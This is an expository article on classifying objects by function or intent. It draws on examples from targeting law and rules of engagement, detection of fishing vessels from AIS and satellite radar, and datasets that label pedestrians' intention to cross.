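# Object classes defined by intent or function rather than appearance

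## What a label can record about function and intent

Object recognition assigns a class, such as "car" or "dog", to something that a camera, radar or other sensor has registered. A correct class can still leave out what the user wanted to know. *A Paradigm Shift* (Kalliatakis, Ehsan and McDonald-Maier, 2017) shows two photographs labelled "camp", one of a summer camp and the other of a refugee camp. The researchers wanted software that could find human rights violations in pictures from the web, and the label "camp", though correct, doesn't help them do that. In a second pair, both pictures contain a gun but only one shows a violation.

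The researchers met the same difficulty when they tried to collect training pictures. For the query "car", 123 of Google's 145 pictures were relevant, as were 124 of Bing's 128. For "child soldiers", the counts were 31 of 176 from Google and 13 of 159 from Bing. These figures deserve little weight, because each query was tried only once, the researchers judged relevance themselves, and part of the gap probably reflects how people caption photographs. The results from the photo-sharing site Flickr are more informative, since the query "armed conflict" returned mostly military parades, which have soldiers and vehicles but no fighting.

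Unlike "car", many classes that people want sensors to recognise depend on what people do with a thing or mean to do with it. Examples include "refugee camp", "fishing vessel", "school", "threat", "hostile vehicle" and "military objective". The thing's visible features may not show whether it belongs to the class. An annotator (a person who labels examples to train a classifier) cannot observe an intention, but can record a proxy, which is something observable, such as speed or heading, that stands in for the function or intent.

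### Three kinds of class

Visible or sensed features are enough to identify members of an appearance class, such as "tracked vehicle". Membership in a function class, such as "school" or "fishing vessel", depends on what people use the object for. Membership in an intent class, such as "hostile vehicle", depends on what the person in control means to do. The same white van can be a panel van by appearance, a delivery vehicle by function, and a hostile vehicle by intent if the driver is carrying a bomb and plans to attack a target with it.

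The noun alone does not show which kind of class it names. Lundgren and Wood (2026) point out in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a yellow Labrador can be defined by its breed and coat-colour genes, or as a dog that hunters traditionally use to retrieve shot birds. Both definitions work in the right setting, but they require different evidence.

Datasets tend to obscure the difference between labels that describe what is visible and labels that require judgment. ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million labelled pictures used to develop much of modern computer vision, covers only nouns, on the theory that nouns are things pictures can show. In *Excavating AI*, Crawford and Paglen object that nouns range from concrete to abstract and from descriptive to judgmental, yet ImageNet treats them all as labels of one type, giving "failure" a set of pictures just as it does "apple".

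Lundgren and Wood write about weapons, where a system's use can diverge from its design within minutes. An insurgent might disable the crash avoidance of a self-driving car and send it at the gate of a military base. Taddeo and Blanchard proposed a definition in 2022 that depends partly on the purpose for which someone deploys a system, so the car would count as an autonomous weapon for the length of that operation. An armed drone would stop counting as one during a flight purely for reconnaissance. Lundgren and Wood prefer to describe the car as an autonomous car "being used as an autonomous weapon", though they allow that there may be good arguments on both sides.

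They worry that, without this distinction, legal rules on weapons might extend to civilian cars or stop applying to armed drones that aren't attacking anything. The distinction also matters for labelling. Whether an object is a weapon depends on its design, which is often visible, so an annotator can record it once. Whether it is being used as a weapon can change over time even if the object doesn't, and this is what the guard at the gate needs to know.

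### When form gives function away

An object's shape is sometimes enough to show what it can be used for. In *The Ecological Approach to Visual Perception* (1979), the American psychologist James J. Gibson used the term affordance for what a thing offers an animal. A flat, level, rigid surface about as high as a person's knees affords sitting for that person, so a child and an adult find different seats in the same room. Gibson held that people see such possibilities directly, without first naming the object and recalling what it is for.

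Louise Stark and Kevin Bowyer turned a version of this idea into a program in the early 1990s. Recognition systems of the time usually compared an object with stored models of particular shapes. Their program instead tested a three-dimensional description of the object for what sitting requires: a roughly level surface of suitable size and height, enough clear space for a body, and stability under load. If the object also had an upright surface in the right place to support a back, the program could assign it to a narrower category of chair. A chair with a new design could pass, and so could a sturdy crate, which would be a mistake only if the user wanted furniture rather than just something to sit on.

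This works for chairs because sitting is a physical relation between a body and a surface, and geometry constrains it tightly. The maker also shaped the chair for that one use, and nobody has a motive to disguise it. A delivery van with a bomb inside differs in all these respects. A program could work out from the van's form that it can carry a ton of cargo along a road, but this is true whether the cargo is parcels or explosives. The shape limits what a driver could do with the van but doesn't show which of those things the driver has chosen. An attacker may also pick a delivery van precisely because the street is full of them, and attackers learn to remove any visible difference that defenders look for.

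Gibson recognised part of this limit. A postbox, he wrote, affords posting a letter only to someone who writes letters in a community with a postal service, and no measurement of the box will reveal the postal service. Irwin (2024), in *Artificial Worlds and Perceptronic Objects*, traces automatic target recognition back to Gibson's studies of perception during the Second World War. On her account, institutions fixed a target's adversarial meaning in advance and then imposed it on the act of recognising the target. An observer has to learn from a briefing that a silhouette means "enemy", whereas anyone can find out that a chair bears weight by trying it.

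An object's behaviour may indicate its function or intent when its shape does not. A van that circles a building, or stops at the same forty houses every morning, reveals more about its purpose than a parked one. Analysts call a record of the movements, contacts and routines of a person, vehicle or place over time a pattern of life, and use it to infer function or intent. The pattern is still a proxy, and it becomes less useful as more harmless people, vehicles or places share it.

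### Hostile act, hostile intent and military objective

Law and military orders define the classes that concern the use of force. The standing rules of engagement for US forces date from 2005, and their unclassified core is reprinted in *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter of a handbook for military lawyers. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other persons or property it has designated for protection. Hostile intent is the threat of imminent use of force against any of these. A hostile act also includes force that would impede the forces' mission, and hostile intent includes the threat of such force. Whether force is imminent depends on all the facts and circumstances known to US forces at the time, and "imminent" need not mean immediate.

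Soldiers may respond to a hostile act or to "demonstrated" hostile intent. The rule depends on the threat a soldier perceives and assesses with the information at hand, and the soldier can only infer the driver's actual state of mind. A soldier can therefore apply the rule in good faith and shoot a man whose brakes had failed. The label "hostile" can then be defensible under the rules even though the man had no hostile intent, so anyone counting errors has to specify whether they are counting breaches of the rules or mistakes about intent.

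The wording also allows very broad readings. According to Gaston (2017), civilians in Afghanistan died because they came too close to a checkpoint or convoy, ran away when international forces approached, or were tending irrigation ditches and crops, all of which were assumed to signal an imminent threat. When coming closer and running away can both support the same label, the label depends much more on what the observer expects than on how the person moves.

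Few soldiers read the standing rules themselves. Commanders adapt them to each mission, and troops receive a short version on a pocket card. Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's War with the Rules of Engagement* cites a retired general's remark that as many as nine subordinate levels amplify the rules. The article followed a September 2025 speech in which Hegseth promised to do away with "stupid rules of engagement", but it still gives 2005 as the date of the latest edition. The parts on particular kinds of operation are classified, including an appendix on indicators of hostile acts and hostile intent in space. The definition of hostile intent is therefore public, but at least some of the lists of indicators are not.

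US authorities can also declare a whole force hostile. US forces may then attack its members without any hostile act or show of intent, unless those members are surrendering or out of the fight through wounds or sickness. The handbook describes this as a shift in the basis for engagement from conduct to status. The shift turns an intent class into something close to an appearance class if the force wears uniforms, but if it doesn't, membership may be as hard to see as intent.

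Soldiers attacking a target outside self-defence must usually also have positive identification. The card that US ground troops carried into Iraq in 2003 defined this as a reasonable certainty that the proposed target was a legitimate military one, without giving a percentage. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, Schmitt and Schauss (2019) write that people discussing targeting in the abstract tend to picture the required certainty as a particular threshold, "certain enough" to go ahead. They offer a framework for thinking about the uncertainty itself.

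Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that extended the Geneva Conventions, defines what makes an object a legitimate target. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. "Purpose" means intended future use, and "use" means what people are doing with the object now. The United States has not ratified the Protocol but applies a very similar definition.

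| Ground | An object that qualifies | What an observer would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Nature | A howitzer | Its form, for the most part |
| Location | A mountain pass on the only road to the front | The map, and where the armies are going |
| Purpose | A hotel that the enemy plans to turn into a barracks | The enemy's plans |
| Use | A house in which officers run a command post | What is happening inside today |

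Nature comes closest to an appearance class, which explains the appeal of proposals to limit autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature. Even for these objects, appearance is not enough, since a howitzer on a museum lawn contributes nothing to military action. Use corresponds to a function class and purpose to an intent class. Location fits none of the three classes because it concerns the situation around the object. If it is unclear whether a house, a school or a place of worship is contributing to military action, the Protocol requires attackers to presume that it is not.

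It is hard for outsiders to know how American targeting staffs currently apply such tests. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The newest public edition is from 2018.

### Where the right answer comes from

Training or testing a classifier requires ground truth, the labels treated as correct. Labels for function and intent come from four main sources, which are prone to different kinds of error.

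The cheapest kind of label records an annotator's judgement. For "tracked vehicle" this is usually good enough, since the annotator can see the tracks. For an intent class, the annotator has only the picture the machine is given and must guess the intent. Crawford and Paglen report that ImageNet's paid workers sorted an average of 50 pictures a minute, and that a pregnant woman asleep in an aeroplane seat was labelled "snob". A classifier trained on such labels learns to predict annotators' guesses. Testing it against more labels from the same people will not expose the problem, because those labels contain the same guesses.

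The usual check on annotators is inter-annotator agreement, which is how often people who label the same item independently give it the same label. Raw agreement flatters them when one label dominates. Two annotators who each mark 95 per cent of vehicles "harmless" entirely at random will still agree on about 90 per cent of them. Researchers therefore correct for chance, often with Cohen's kappa:

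$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance, so kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Low agreement suggests that the picture or the instruction does not settle the label. High agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems, because two people who share a prejudice about what a bomber looks like will consistently agree.

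Rules and simulations produce labels without this uncertainty, but those labels may not reflect real intent. If a rule labels every car that passes a warning sign without slowing down a "threat", a classifier with a perfect score has only learned the rule, and its score doesn't measure how well it detects real threats. In a simulation, the organisers know who the attacker is because they wrote the script. The US handbook recommends exercises of this kind for teaching soldiers to recognise hostile intent, in which role players might walk up to a checkpoint calmly, grow agitated and eventually open fire. These labels are certain, but they describe acted behaviour. At a real checkpoint, an attacker may hide any agitation, and a traveller may be agitated only because he is late for work.

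A label based on the later outcome, whether the driver attacks or drives on, comes closer to recording intent. But the people who need the label most will often act before the outcome is known. If soldiers shoot the driver, nobody sees what he would have done at the barrier, and the case never gets a trustworthy label unless a search of the car turns something up. Driving on doesn't prove innocence either, since an attacker may lose his nerve or come back on a day with fewer guards.

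The remaining source is an outside record, such as a ship register, a licence, a court file or a search report. These records are valuable because they do not come from the sensor under test. However, a register lists the function that someone declared, perhaps years ago, and a boat with a valid fishing licence can still carry other cargo. A search report is better evidence of what a boat was doing on a particular trip, but it exists only for boats that somebody chose to search, and those are seldom a representative sample of all boats.

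All four raise the question of construct validity, the degree to which a measure reflects the unobservable thing it is meant to measure. Psychologists faced this question long before computer vision researchers did, because intelligence and anxiety are not visible either. No single test establishes construct validity. Researchers check whether the measure correlates with other measures of the same thing, whether it correlates only weakly with measures of different things, and whether it predicts the outcomes it should. A "hostility" score for vehicles, for example, should be higher for those that go on to attack, and it should not simply measure speed.

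Crawford and Paglen examine the assumptions behind the labels in JAFFE, a dataset of photographs of ten Japanese women making seven facial expressions. Researchers have used it widely to train software to recognize emotions. Accepting its labels means assuming that emotions are visual concepts, that there are six of them plus a neutral state, and that expressions correspond to feelings in a fixed way that is the same for all the women. Annotators could agree on every label even if all of these assumptions were false. The women were also posing, so a picture labeled "anger" shows someone imitating anger.

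### Target profiles and rare classes

In a weapon that fires on sensor data, a proxy for the target triggers the strike. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British organisation that works for public scrutiny of weapons, set out this idea in a 2019 discussion paper. Any system that finds and strikes targets without a person assessing the sensor data needs a target profile, which is the pattern of sensor data that the system treats as representing a target. Existing weapons use weight, the heat shape of a vehicle, an acoustic signature or a radar signature.

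Moyes's plainest example is the landmine. International law defines an anti-personnel mine as one designed to explode through the presence, proximity or contact of a person. A typical one uses a spring and detonates when something heavier than about 10 kilograms presses on it. An anti-vehicle mine works the same way, but its threshold is about 150 kilograms. For each type, Moyes draws two overlapping sets, one of things that exert enough pressure and one of intended targets. Animals, for example, exert enough pressure without being intended targets.

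Moyes's diagram gives "people" as the intended targets of the anti-personnel mine, which understates the gap between what triggers the mine and whom it is meant for. The army that lays the mine is targeting enemy soldiers, and Moyes's text lists other people among the things that set it off by mistake. So the mine uses weight as a proxy for a person, and a person as a proxy for an enemy soldier. A better sensor could tell a person from a goat, but Moyes doubts that any marker of combatant identity could reliably tell a soldier from a farmer, because that identity can change.

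A narrow profile also misses real targets whose signatures differ slightly from it. If machine learning produced the profile, it may wrongly match things that look nothing like the target to a person, and a commander then has little chance of anticipating these errors. Moyes considers a weapon that homes in on the heat of vehicle engines when the commander wants to hit enemy armour. He notes that its chance of hitting a military vehicle may depend directly on how many civilian vehicles are in the area. With the same sensor and profile, a strike is therefore less reliable on a market day than on an empty plain.

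Bayes' rule makes this exact. Let $H$ stand for "this vehicle is hostile" and $E$ for "the system raised an alarm". In odds form:

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)}$$

The left side is the odds that an alarm is correct. The first factor on the right is the odds that a vehicle is hostile before any alarm. These odds follow from the base rate, which is the share of all observed vehicles that are hostile. The other factor, the likelihood ratio $L$, is how many times more likely the alarm is to go off for a hostile vehicle than for a harmless one. False alarms outnumber true ones whenever the prior odds are below $1/L$.

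A rare class easily falls below that line. Nearly every vehicle at a checkpoint is harmless, so even a small false-alarm rate produces more alarms than perfect detection of the few hostile ones. Detecting more attackers helps little, since $P(E \mid H)$ cannot exceed 1. Most of the possible improvement comes from reducing false alarms. Overall accuracy is a poor guide, because a system that never raises an alarm classifies almost every car correctly.

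The ditches in Gaston's account are an example of a weak likelihood ratio. A man burying a bomb by a road bends over and digs, and so does a farmer clearing a channel. If farmers dig every day, seeing a man dig changes the odds very little, however alarming it looks. More cues help only to the extent that each adds information the others lack. For intent classes, the base rate is also usually a guess, because measuring it would require correct labels for a representative sample of vehicles, and those labels are not available.

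Any claim to recognise a function or an intention has to answer four questions: what the class means, what the annotator or sensor recorded, what stood in for function or intent, and how anyone found out whether the label was right. For a landmine, the class means an enemy soldier, the sensor records the compression of a spring, and the stand-in is a weight above 10 kilograms. Somebody has to go and look after the explosion to find out whether the label was right.

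## Fishing vessels recognised by how they move

"Fishing vessel" is a class defined by function, and an observer can often tell that a ship belongs to it without seeing the ship. Industrial fishing takes hours of slow, distinctive movement, and many large ships broadcast their position every few seconds. A record of those positions is a pattern of life, and it usually shows a vessel's function more clearly than a picture of its hull does.

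### Two networks and two kinds of label

The broadcasts come from the automatic identification system (AIS), a radio transponder designed to prevent collisions. It sends a vessel's identity, position, speed and turning angle to nearby ships, and receivers on land and on satellites also pick up these messages. Every six minutes it also transmits details such as the ship's name, type and destination. Crews enter most of these details by hand, and *Where did the vessels go?*, a study of the European Union's fishing fleet, warns that they are prone to error. A captain can also hide that a vessel is fishing by entering a type other than "fishing", so the vessel's movement is better evidence than its declared type.

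Global Fishing Watch, a non-profit organisation in Washington, uses AIS to map fishing worldwide. Kroodsma, Mayorga and colleagues described its method in *Tracking the global footprint of fisheries* (2018). They processed 22 billion positions from 2012 to 2016 and trained two convolutional neural networks, programs that learn patterns from labelled examples. One network uses a vessel's track to sort it into one of six fishing classes, such as trawlers and longliners, or six non-fishing classes, with 95 per cent accuracy. Its training labels came from official fleet registers, which the team matched to 45,441 fishing and non-fishing vessels.

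The other network marks the positions at which a vessel is fishing. No fleet register lists these positions, so fisheries experts went through vessel tracks and used their judgement to label each point "fishing" or "not-fishing", according to Global Fishing Watch. The training data covered 503 vessels, and the team reported an accuracy above 90 per cent.

The resulting dataset contains more than 70,000 fishing vessels and 40 million hours of fishing in 2016 alone. These are a small part of the world's estimated 2.9 million motorised fishing vessels, but they include 50 to 75 per cent of the active ones longer than 24 metres.

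The two accuracy figures aren't comparable. The 95 per cent measures agreement with what owners declared to a register. The 90 per cent measures agreement with experts who judged from the tracks and may have mistaken a long search for a tow.

### Gear that dictates the course

Tracks are informative because fishing gear restricts how a vessel can move. A trawler tows a net through the water or along the seabed. The drag keeps it to a few knots for hours, and it often passes repeatedly over the same ground. A longliner sets a line of baited hooks, often tens of kilometres long, leaves it in the water, and then follows it slowly while the crew hauls it in. A purse seiner circles a school of fish with a wall of net, draws the bottom closed, and lies almost still while the crew brings the net aboard.

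de Souza, Boerder and colleagues (2016), in *Improving Fishing Pattern Detection from Satellite AIS Using Data Mining*, had already developed ways to detect each of these three kinds of fishing from satellite AIS. *Bridging the gap in fishing effort mapping*, which covers protected areas in the Italian region of Campania, locates trawling from the towing tracks and purse seining from the clusters of positions that a vessel leaves as it drifts while hauling. Some researchers use a much cruder rule. *Characterizing Industrial and Artisanal Fishing Vessel Catch Composition Using Environmental DNA* infers fishing wherever a vessel slowed below 4 knots and zigzagged.

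Movement is good evidence of fishing because a vessel can't fish without moving in a characteristic way. A trawler, for example, can't tow its net at the speed of a container ship. If a fishing vessel is transmitting its position, the probability that its track shows this kind of movement is close to 1, so few are missed. The number of false alarms depends on how many other vessels move the same way. Survey ships tow instruments along slow parallel lines, and freighters drift while waiting for a berth. Knowing the type of vessel removes many of these false alarms.

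Fishing vessels are also common, which reduces the share of false alarms. Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024), in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, estimate that they make up 42 to 49 per cent of the vessels detected in their radar survey, mostly in coastal waters. Suppose a sign is ten times as likely when a vessel is fishing as when it isn't. If half the vessels are fishing, about one alarm in eleven is false. At a checkpoint where one car in 10,000 is hostile, an equally strong sign would produce about 999 false alarms in every 1,000.

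### What counts as an hour of fishing

Fishing also leaves records that don't come from the transponder, so researchers can check the labels more easily than for most functions. Natale, Gibin and colleagues (2015), in *Mapping Fishing Effort through AIS Data*, identified fishing by Swedish vessels from their speed profiles and validated the method against logbooks. Kroodsma and colleagues compared their totals with the effort that regional fisheries bodies reported and found strongly positive relationships. They also found that Chinese vessels fished much less during the annual summer bans and at the Chinese New Year, while other fleets fished less at weekends and at Christmas. These dips don't show that the network can tell towing from steaming, because a boat that stays in port adds no fishing hours under any method.

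Hintzen and colleagues compared Global Fishing Watch's "fishing events" with records of gear deployment from two fleets that trawl in midwater in the Northeast Atlantic. The locations agreed well, but the number and length of the events did not, and the researchers concluded that the data overstated these fleets' effort. Joo, in *Journal article clarifies how Global Fishing Watch fishing data is generated*, replied that the general model was never meant to separate searching, setting, hauling and leaving gear in the water. An event only groups consecutive positions that the model classifies as fishing, so it needn't match a single haul.

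Both sides can be right, because they mean different things by fishing. A skipper who spends six hours looking for mackerel and one hour with the net out has fished for seven hours if searching counts, and for one if it doesn't. The difference hardly matters when mapping where fleets work, but it matters a great deal when estimating how long nets were in the water. Kroodsma and colleagues had defined fishing hours as "the time spent fishing", which doesn't settle whether searching counts, and Joo writes that Global Fishing Watch is exploring other names for the datasets. The organisation is also building models for particular gears, and its *Platform and Data Updates* lists a new general fishing model among its 2026 releases.

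### Vessels that do not transmit

Many fishing vessels have no transponder or don't use it, so researchers look for them with radar satellites. Synthetic aperture radar sends out microwaves and records the echoes, so it works at night and through cloud. Each of the European Sentinel-1 satellites covers most coastal waters every 12 days, at a resolution of about 20 metres. A vessel appears as a few bright pixels, and by the next pass it has gone, so the images don't show the track that analysts would use to recognise fishing.

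Paolo, Lin and colleagues (2022) assembled 991 such images with 243,018 labelled objects for *xView3-SAR*. The US Defense Innovation Unit and Global Fishing Watch used them in a 2021 contest for programs that find vessels and identify which are fishing vessels. Professional annotators were asked only to mark each object as "vessel" or "non-vessel" and rate their confidence. The team acknowledges that people often cannot tell a fishing vessel from another vessel in these images. To assign the "fishing" labels, the team instead matched radar detections to ships broadcasting AIS, then took each ship's function from its AIS reports, vessel registers and the 2018 track classifier.

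The dataset was meant to help find "dark" vessels, which conventional monitoring misses, but only vessels that broadcast could be labelled as fishing or non-fishing. In the images that decided the contest, about 63 per cent of the objects were vessels, but only 17 per cent of the objects had such a label, so almost three-quarters of the vessels had none. The best program reached an F1 score of 0.84 for fishing. (F1 combines the share of real cases found with the share of reported cases that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.) That score applies only to vessels that broadcast. It doesn't measure how well the program works on those that don't, which may differ in size, build and habits.

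For their global survey, Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues compared 23 million radar detections from 2017 to 2021 with 53 billion AIS positions. They concluded that 72 to 76 per cent of industrial fishing vessels were not publicly tracked, compared with 21 to 30 per cent of transport and energy vessels. Their neural network distinguishes the two groups using the vessel's length, estimated from the radar, and eleven maps of the surrounding 100 kilometres or so, showing such things as depth, distance from port, water temperature and usual traffic. The team trained it on vessels whose identity was known from AIS, and it classified 90.5 per cent of a test set correctly. Because it relies on size and place rather than movement, it gives two vessels of the same length at the same spot the same label, even if one is fishing and the other is carrying cargo.

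The result also depends on an assumed base rate, since nobody knows what share of untracked vessels fish. The researchers first calibrated the network on equal numbers of fishing and non-fishing vessels. When they used two fishing vessels for every non-fishing one, the network classed 77 per cent of untracked vessels as fishing. With the reverse ratio, it classed 63 per cent as fishing. The main conclusion, that most industrial fishing vessels are untracked, would hold even if little more than a quarter of untracked vessels fished. About 30,000 untracked vessels were present at any time, and the team's figures imply roughly 8,000 tracked fishing vessels.

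The exact percentage is less reliable, because the team expects the network to misclassify some pleasure craft in the Norwegian fjords as fishing vessels and to miss some fishing vessels in Southeast Asia. The radar also misses most boats under 15 metres. But the pattern west of the Korean Peninsula, where fishing vessels were most concentrated, does look like fishing. Activity there peaked every May, during China's ban on fishing in its own waters, and fell by 85 per cent when North Korea shut its borders in the pandemic.

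### Fishing in protected areas

Two teams used this kind of radar data to study marine protected areas, and their results seem to conflict. Seguin, Le Manach and colleagues (*Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing*, 2025) detected industrial fishing in 47 per cent of coastal protected areas between 2022 and 2024, and 67 per cent of the vessel detections there were untracked. Raynor, Orofino and colleagues (*Little-to-no industrial fishing occurs in fully and highly protected marine areas*, 2025) found an average of one fishing vessel per 20,000 square kilometres when the satellite passed, a ninth of the density in unprotected national waters.

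Beckwith explains in *Two studies reveal global patterns of industrial fishing across marine protected areas* that Raynor's team looked at 455 areas that ban industrial fishing outright, while Seguin's team looked at a much larger set with a wide range of protection. Seguin and colleagues report that 80 per cent of the vessels found in the strictest category were untracked, but this percentage doesn't show how many vessels were there.

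A radar image can't show whether a fishing vessel is fishing or just passing through, so Seguin and Mouillot, in *Most industrial fishing in marine protected areas goes unmonitored*, compared the number of radar detections in a protected area with the fishing activity that Global Fishing Watch had estimated there from AIS. The two were highly correlated. This is a reasonable basis for estimating fishing across many areas, and counting untracked vessels raised the estimate by 28 per cent. But it is a poor way to tell whether any one vessel was fishing, because a busy area attracts both boats that are fishing and boats in transit.

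Even a vessel known to be fishing in a protected area may be doing so legally. Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues detected more than 20 untracked fishing vessels a week on average in the Great Barrier Reef Marine Park, but much of the park is open to licensed fishing. The Nature Conservancy's *Strictly Protected Marine Areas Can Effectively Deter Most Industrial Fishing* shows a small section of the park where both radar and AIS indicate high compliance with the bans on industrial fishing.

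### From fishing to illegal fishing

Whether fishing is illegal depends on the rules as well as on what the vessel does. The same tow can be lawful for a vessel with a licence and unused quota but unlawful for one that lacks either. An analyst can compare a vessel's track with a boundary, but the track doesn't show the vessel's licence, quota or catch.

Inspectors therefore need outside records. Global Seafood Alliance's *Study synthesizes more than 100 billion GPS positions from 200,000 vessels* describes how researchers linked vessel tracks to more than 40 public registers to find vessels that had changed flag and places where vessels may have fished without authorisation. Officials can now make similar checks on individual vessels, according to Global Fishing Watch's *In landmark year for ocean transparency* (2026), which also reports that the organisation helped bring about over 400 actions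 against vessels in 2025. The organisation made this count itself, and it counted actions rather than convictions. Register data can also be out of date. As of August 2026, Global Fishing Watch had paused updates from the Canadian, Ecuadorian and EU registers because changes at the source had broken the connection.

Illegal fishing is easiest to infer from a vessel's movements where all fishing is banned. In January 2025, tracking data and satellite analysis revealed fourteen longliners in a closed part of the Cordillera de Coiba, a protected area off Panama. Grist's sponsored article *The ocean is awash in data. The challenge is seeing what matters* reports that the authorities used the data to build cases against several vessels, which led to the largest illegal-fishing seizure in the country's marine protected areas.

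Elsewhere, detections mostly help inspectors decide which boats to board. In June 2026, Global Fishing Watch released eleven indicators of the risk of illegal fishing, including the length of a vessel's voyages, its meetings at sea, and how many encounters separate it from a listed offender. Its chief executive, Tony Long, writes in *Illegal fishing thrives out of sight. Transparency brings it into view* (2026) that the indicators "are not evidence of wrongdoing". The caution is justified, especially for the indicator that counts encounters, which can raise a vessel's assessed risk because of whom it met.

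### What a silent transponder shows

Many untracked vessels have never had to carry AIS, and others transmit where satellite reception is poor. Most industrial fishing vessels are untracked, so being untracked does little on its own to raise the odds that a particular vessel is breaking the law. It is more informative when a vessel that normally transmits suddenly stops transmitting, though the fault may still lie with the receiver. Global Fishing Watch's *Data Vendor Transition* reports that the volume of AIS data fell worldwide when the organisation changed supplier in April 2026, although actual activity did not decline. Global Fishing Watch's *IUU Fishing Risk Insights Dataset Release* accordingly counts suspected switch-offs separately from other unexplained gaps.

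Repeated AIS gaps are better evidence of intent than a single gap. FIU News' *Now you see them* describes a study of more than 3,600 journeys off West Africa on which fishing vessels appeared to have disabled AIS on purpose. By the university's account, eleven ships made 73 per cent of these journeys, and the gaps were concentrated in places such as the outer edges of national waters. Poor reception is unlikely to affect the same few ships repeatedly. The pattern still doesn't show why the crews turned AIS off, since captains also do so to hide good fishing grounds from competitors or to avoid pirates, who operate in the Gulf of Guinea. Stephen Pires, one of the researchers, recommends boarding the eleven ships and asking for their documents, which seems about as much as the evidence supports.

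Most of the other ways crews avoid classification change what is recorded rather than how they fish. They can enter a false ship type, broadcast a false position or use another vessel's identity. Wooden and fibreglass hulls return a weaker radar echo than metal ones, and crews can predict when satellites will pass overhead. Changing how a vessel moves is much harder. A trawler could tow in a straight line to resemble a ship in transit, but it would still be too slow, and a longliner that never went back along its line would lose its catch. A boat suspected of smuggling doesn't face this constraint, because its cargo hardly affects how it has to move.

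Global Fishing Watch reports that adding optical images from the Sentinel-2 satellites effectively tripled its detection capacity in 2025. But an optical image also shows a vessel at only one moment, so when a crew switches off its transponder, analysts usually have to rely on the vessel's size, appearance and location instead of its movement.

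## Intention judged from video of pedestrians and street fights

Video shows movement, which a radar image of a fishing boat does not. Video of a person also shows their posture and where they are looking. Several teams have shown people a few seconds of footage and asked what someone in it intends to do. Some teams use the answers as labels for training software, and others compare them with what happened next.

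### Wanting to cross and crossing

A self-driving car needs to know which people at the kerb might step out. Rasouli, Kotseruba and colleagues (2019) studied this in *PIE* (Pedestrian Intention Estimation), using over six hours of dashboard video from downtown Toronto. They distinguish the intention to cross, a state of mind that nobody can observe directly, from crossing, an action that a camera records. A person may step into the road to look for a bus without wanting to cross, or may want to cross but stay on the kerb because cars keep coming.

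To get true labels for intention, the team would have had to interview people in the street and then watch what they did after the car had passed. They judged this infeasible and asked viewers to rate the footage instead.

The study used one clip for each of 1,842 pedestrians. Each clip showed about three seconds of the approach and stopped 1.5 to 3 seconds before the event a model would have to anticipate. If the car was standing still, the clip came from before the pedestrian began to cross. The first and last frames stayed on the screen for four seconds each, with a red arrow above the pedestrian. After watching the clip once, viewers answered the question "Does this pedestrian want to cross the street?" on a five-point scale from definite no to definite yes.

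In a laboratory, five people rated every clip. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay, added ten more answers per clip. Over 700 people took part in total. The team averaged the answers for each pedestrian, rescaled the average to run from 0 to 1, and rounded it to a yes or no.

The team measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly. It came to 0.97 in the laboratory and 0.93 online. These figures describe how reliable the average of five or ten people is, which is the right thing to measure if the average is the label. They flatter the individual viewer, though. If $r_k$ is the reliability of an average of $k$ ratings, the reliability of a single rating is

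$$r_1 = \frac{r_k}{k-(k-1)\,r_k}$$

This gives 0.87 for one person in the laboratory and only 0.57 for one online worker. The averages were exactly "not sure" for only ten pedestrians. Some were near the kerb or already in the road but busy with a phone or another person, and nearby bus stops also confused viewers.

All fifteen viewers could still share a mistake, such as taking a man who is waiting for a lift for someone about to cross.

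### One pedestrian with two labels

Suppose a woman stands at the kerb and watches the oncoming traffic. Nine of fifteen viewers choose 5, four choose 4 and two choose 3. The average is 4.47, which rescales to 0.87 and rounds to 1, so her intention label is "wants to cross". No driver slows down, and she is still on the kerb when the car with the camera goes by, so her outcome label is "did not cross". The outcome label depends partly on the driver. If the driver had braked, she would have walked and that label would have changed, even though the clip and her wishes were the same.

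Cases like hers make up almost half the dataset:

| | Crossed in front of the car | Did not cross in front of the car |
|---|---|---|
| Rated as wanting to cross | 512 | 898 |
| Rated as not wanting to cross | 2 | 430 |

The viewers answered "no" for only two of the 514 people who crossed. If the ratings were unrelated to crossing, about 120 would have had a "no". Rasouli and colleagues find this reassuring, and it is good evidence that a "no" is informative. A "yes" is much harder to check, because the 898 people who didn't cross include some who wanted to but waited, and probably some whom the viewers misread, and the footage doesn't show which are which.

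The team then trained a neural network to predict the viewers' yes-or-no answers from half a second of video. When given the pedestrian's position and the surrounding part of the picture, it agreed with the viewers 79 per cent of the time. But the viewers answered "yes" for 77 per cent of all the pedestrians. If the test set has the same mix as the whole dataset, a program that always answered "yes" would be almost as accurate and would match the network's F1 score of 0.87. Adding the network's estimate of intention to a second model, which forecasts where the pedestrian will walk, reduced the forecasting error by about 4 per cent, while adding a forecast of the car's speed reduced it by 10 per cent.

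### Which label recent models predict

Much of the later research on "crossing intention" predicts whether a pedestrian will cross, rather than whether they intend to. The usual task comes from *Benchmark for Evaluating Pedestrian Action Prediction*, in which a program gets about half a second of video and must predict what the pedestrian will do one to two seconds later. The title calls this an action, and the label records what the pedestrian went on to do.

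Researchers usually test on PIE together with JAAD (Joint Attention for Autonomous Driving), an earlier set of 346 clips introduced in *Are They Going to Cross?* (Rasouli, Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2017). JAAD's makers list it as having no intention labels, but *Can Reasons Help Improve Pedestrian Intent Estimation?* (2024) counts it among the datasets that provide intent, which shows how easily the two kinds of label are confused.

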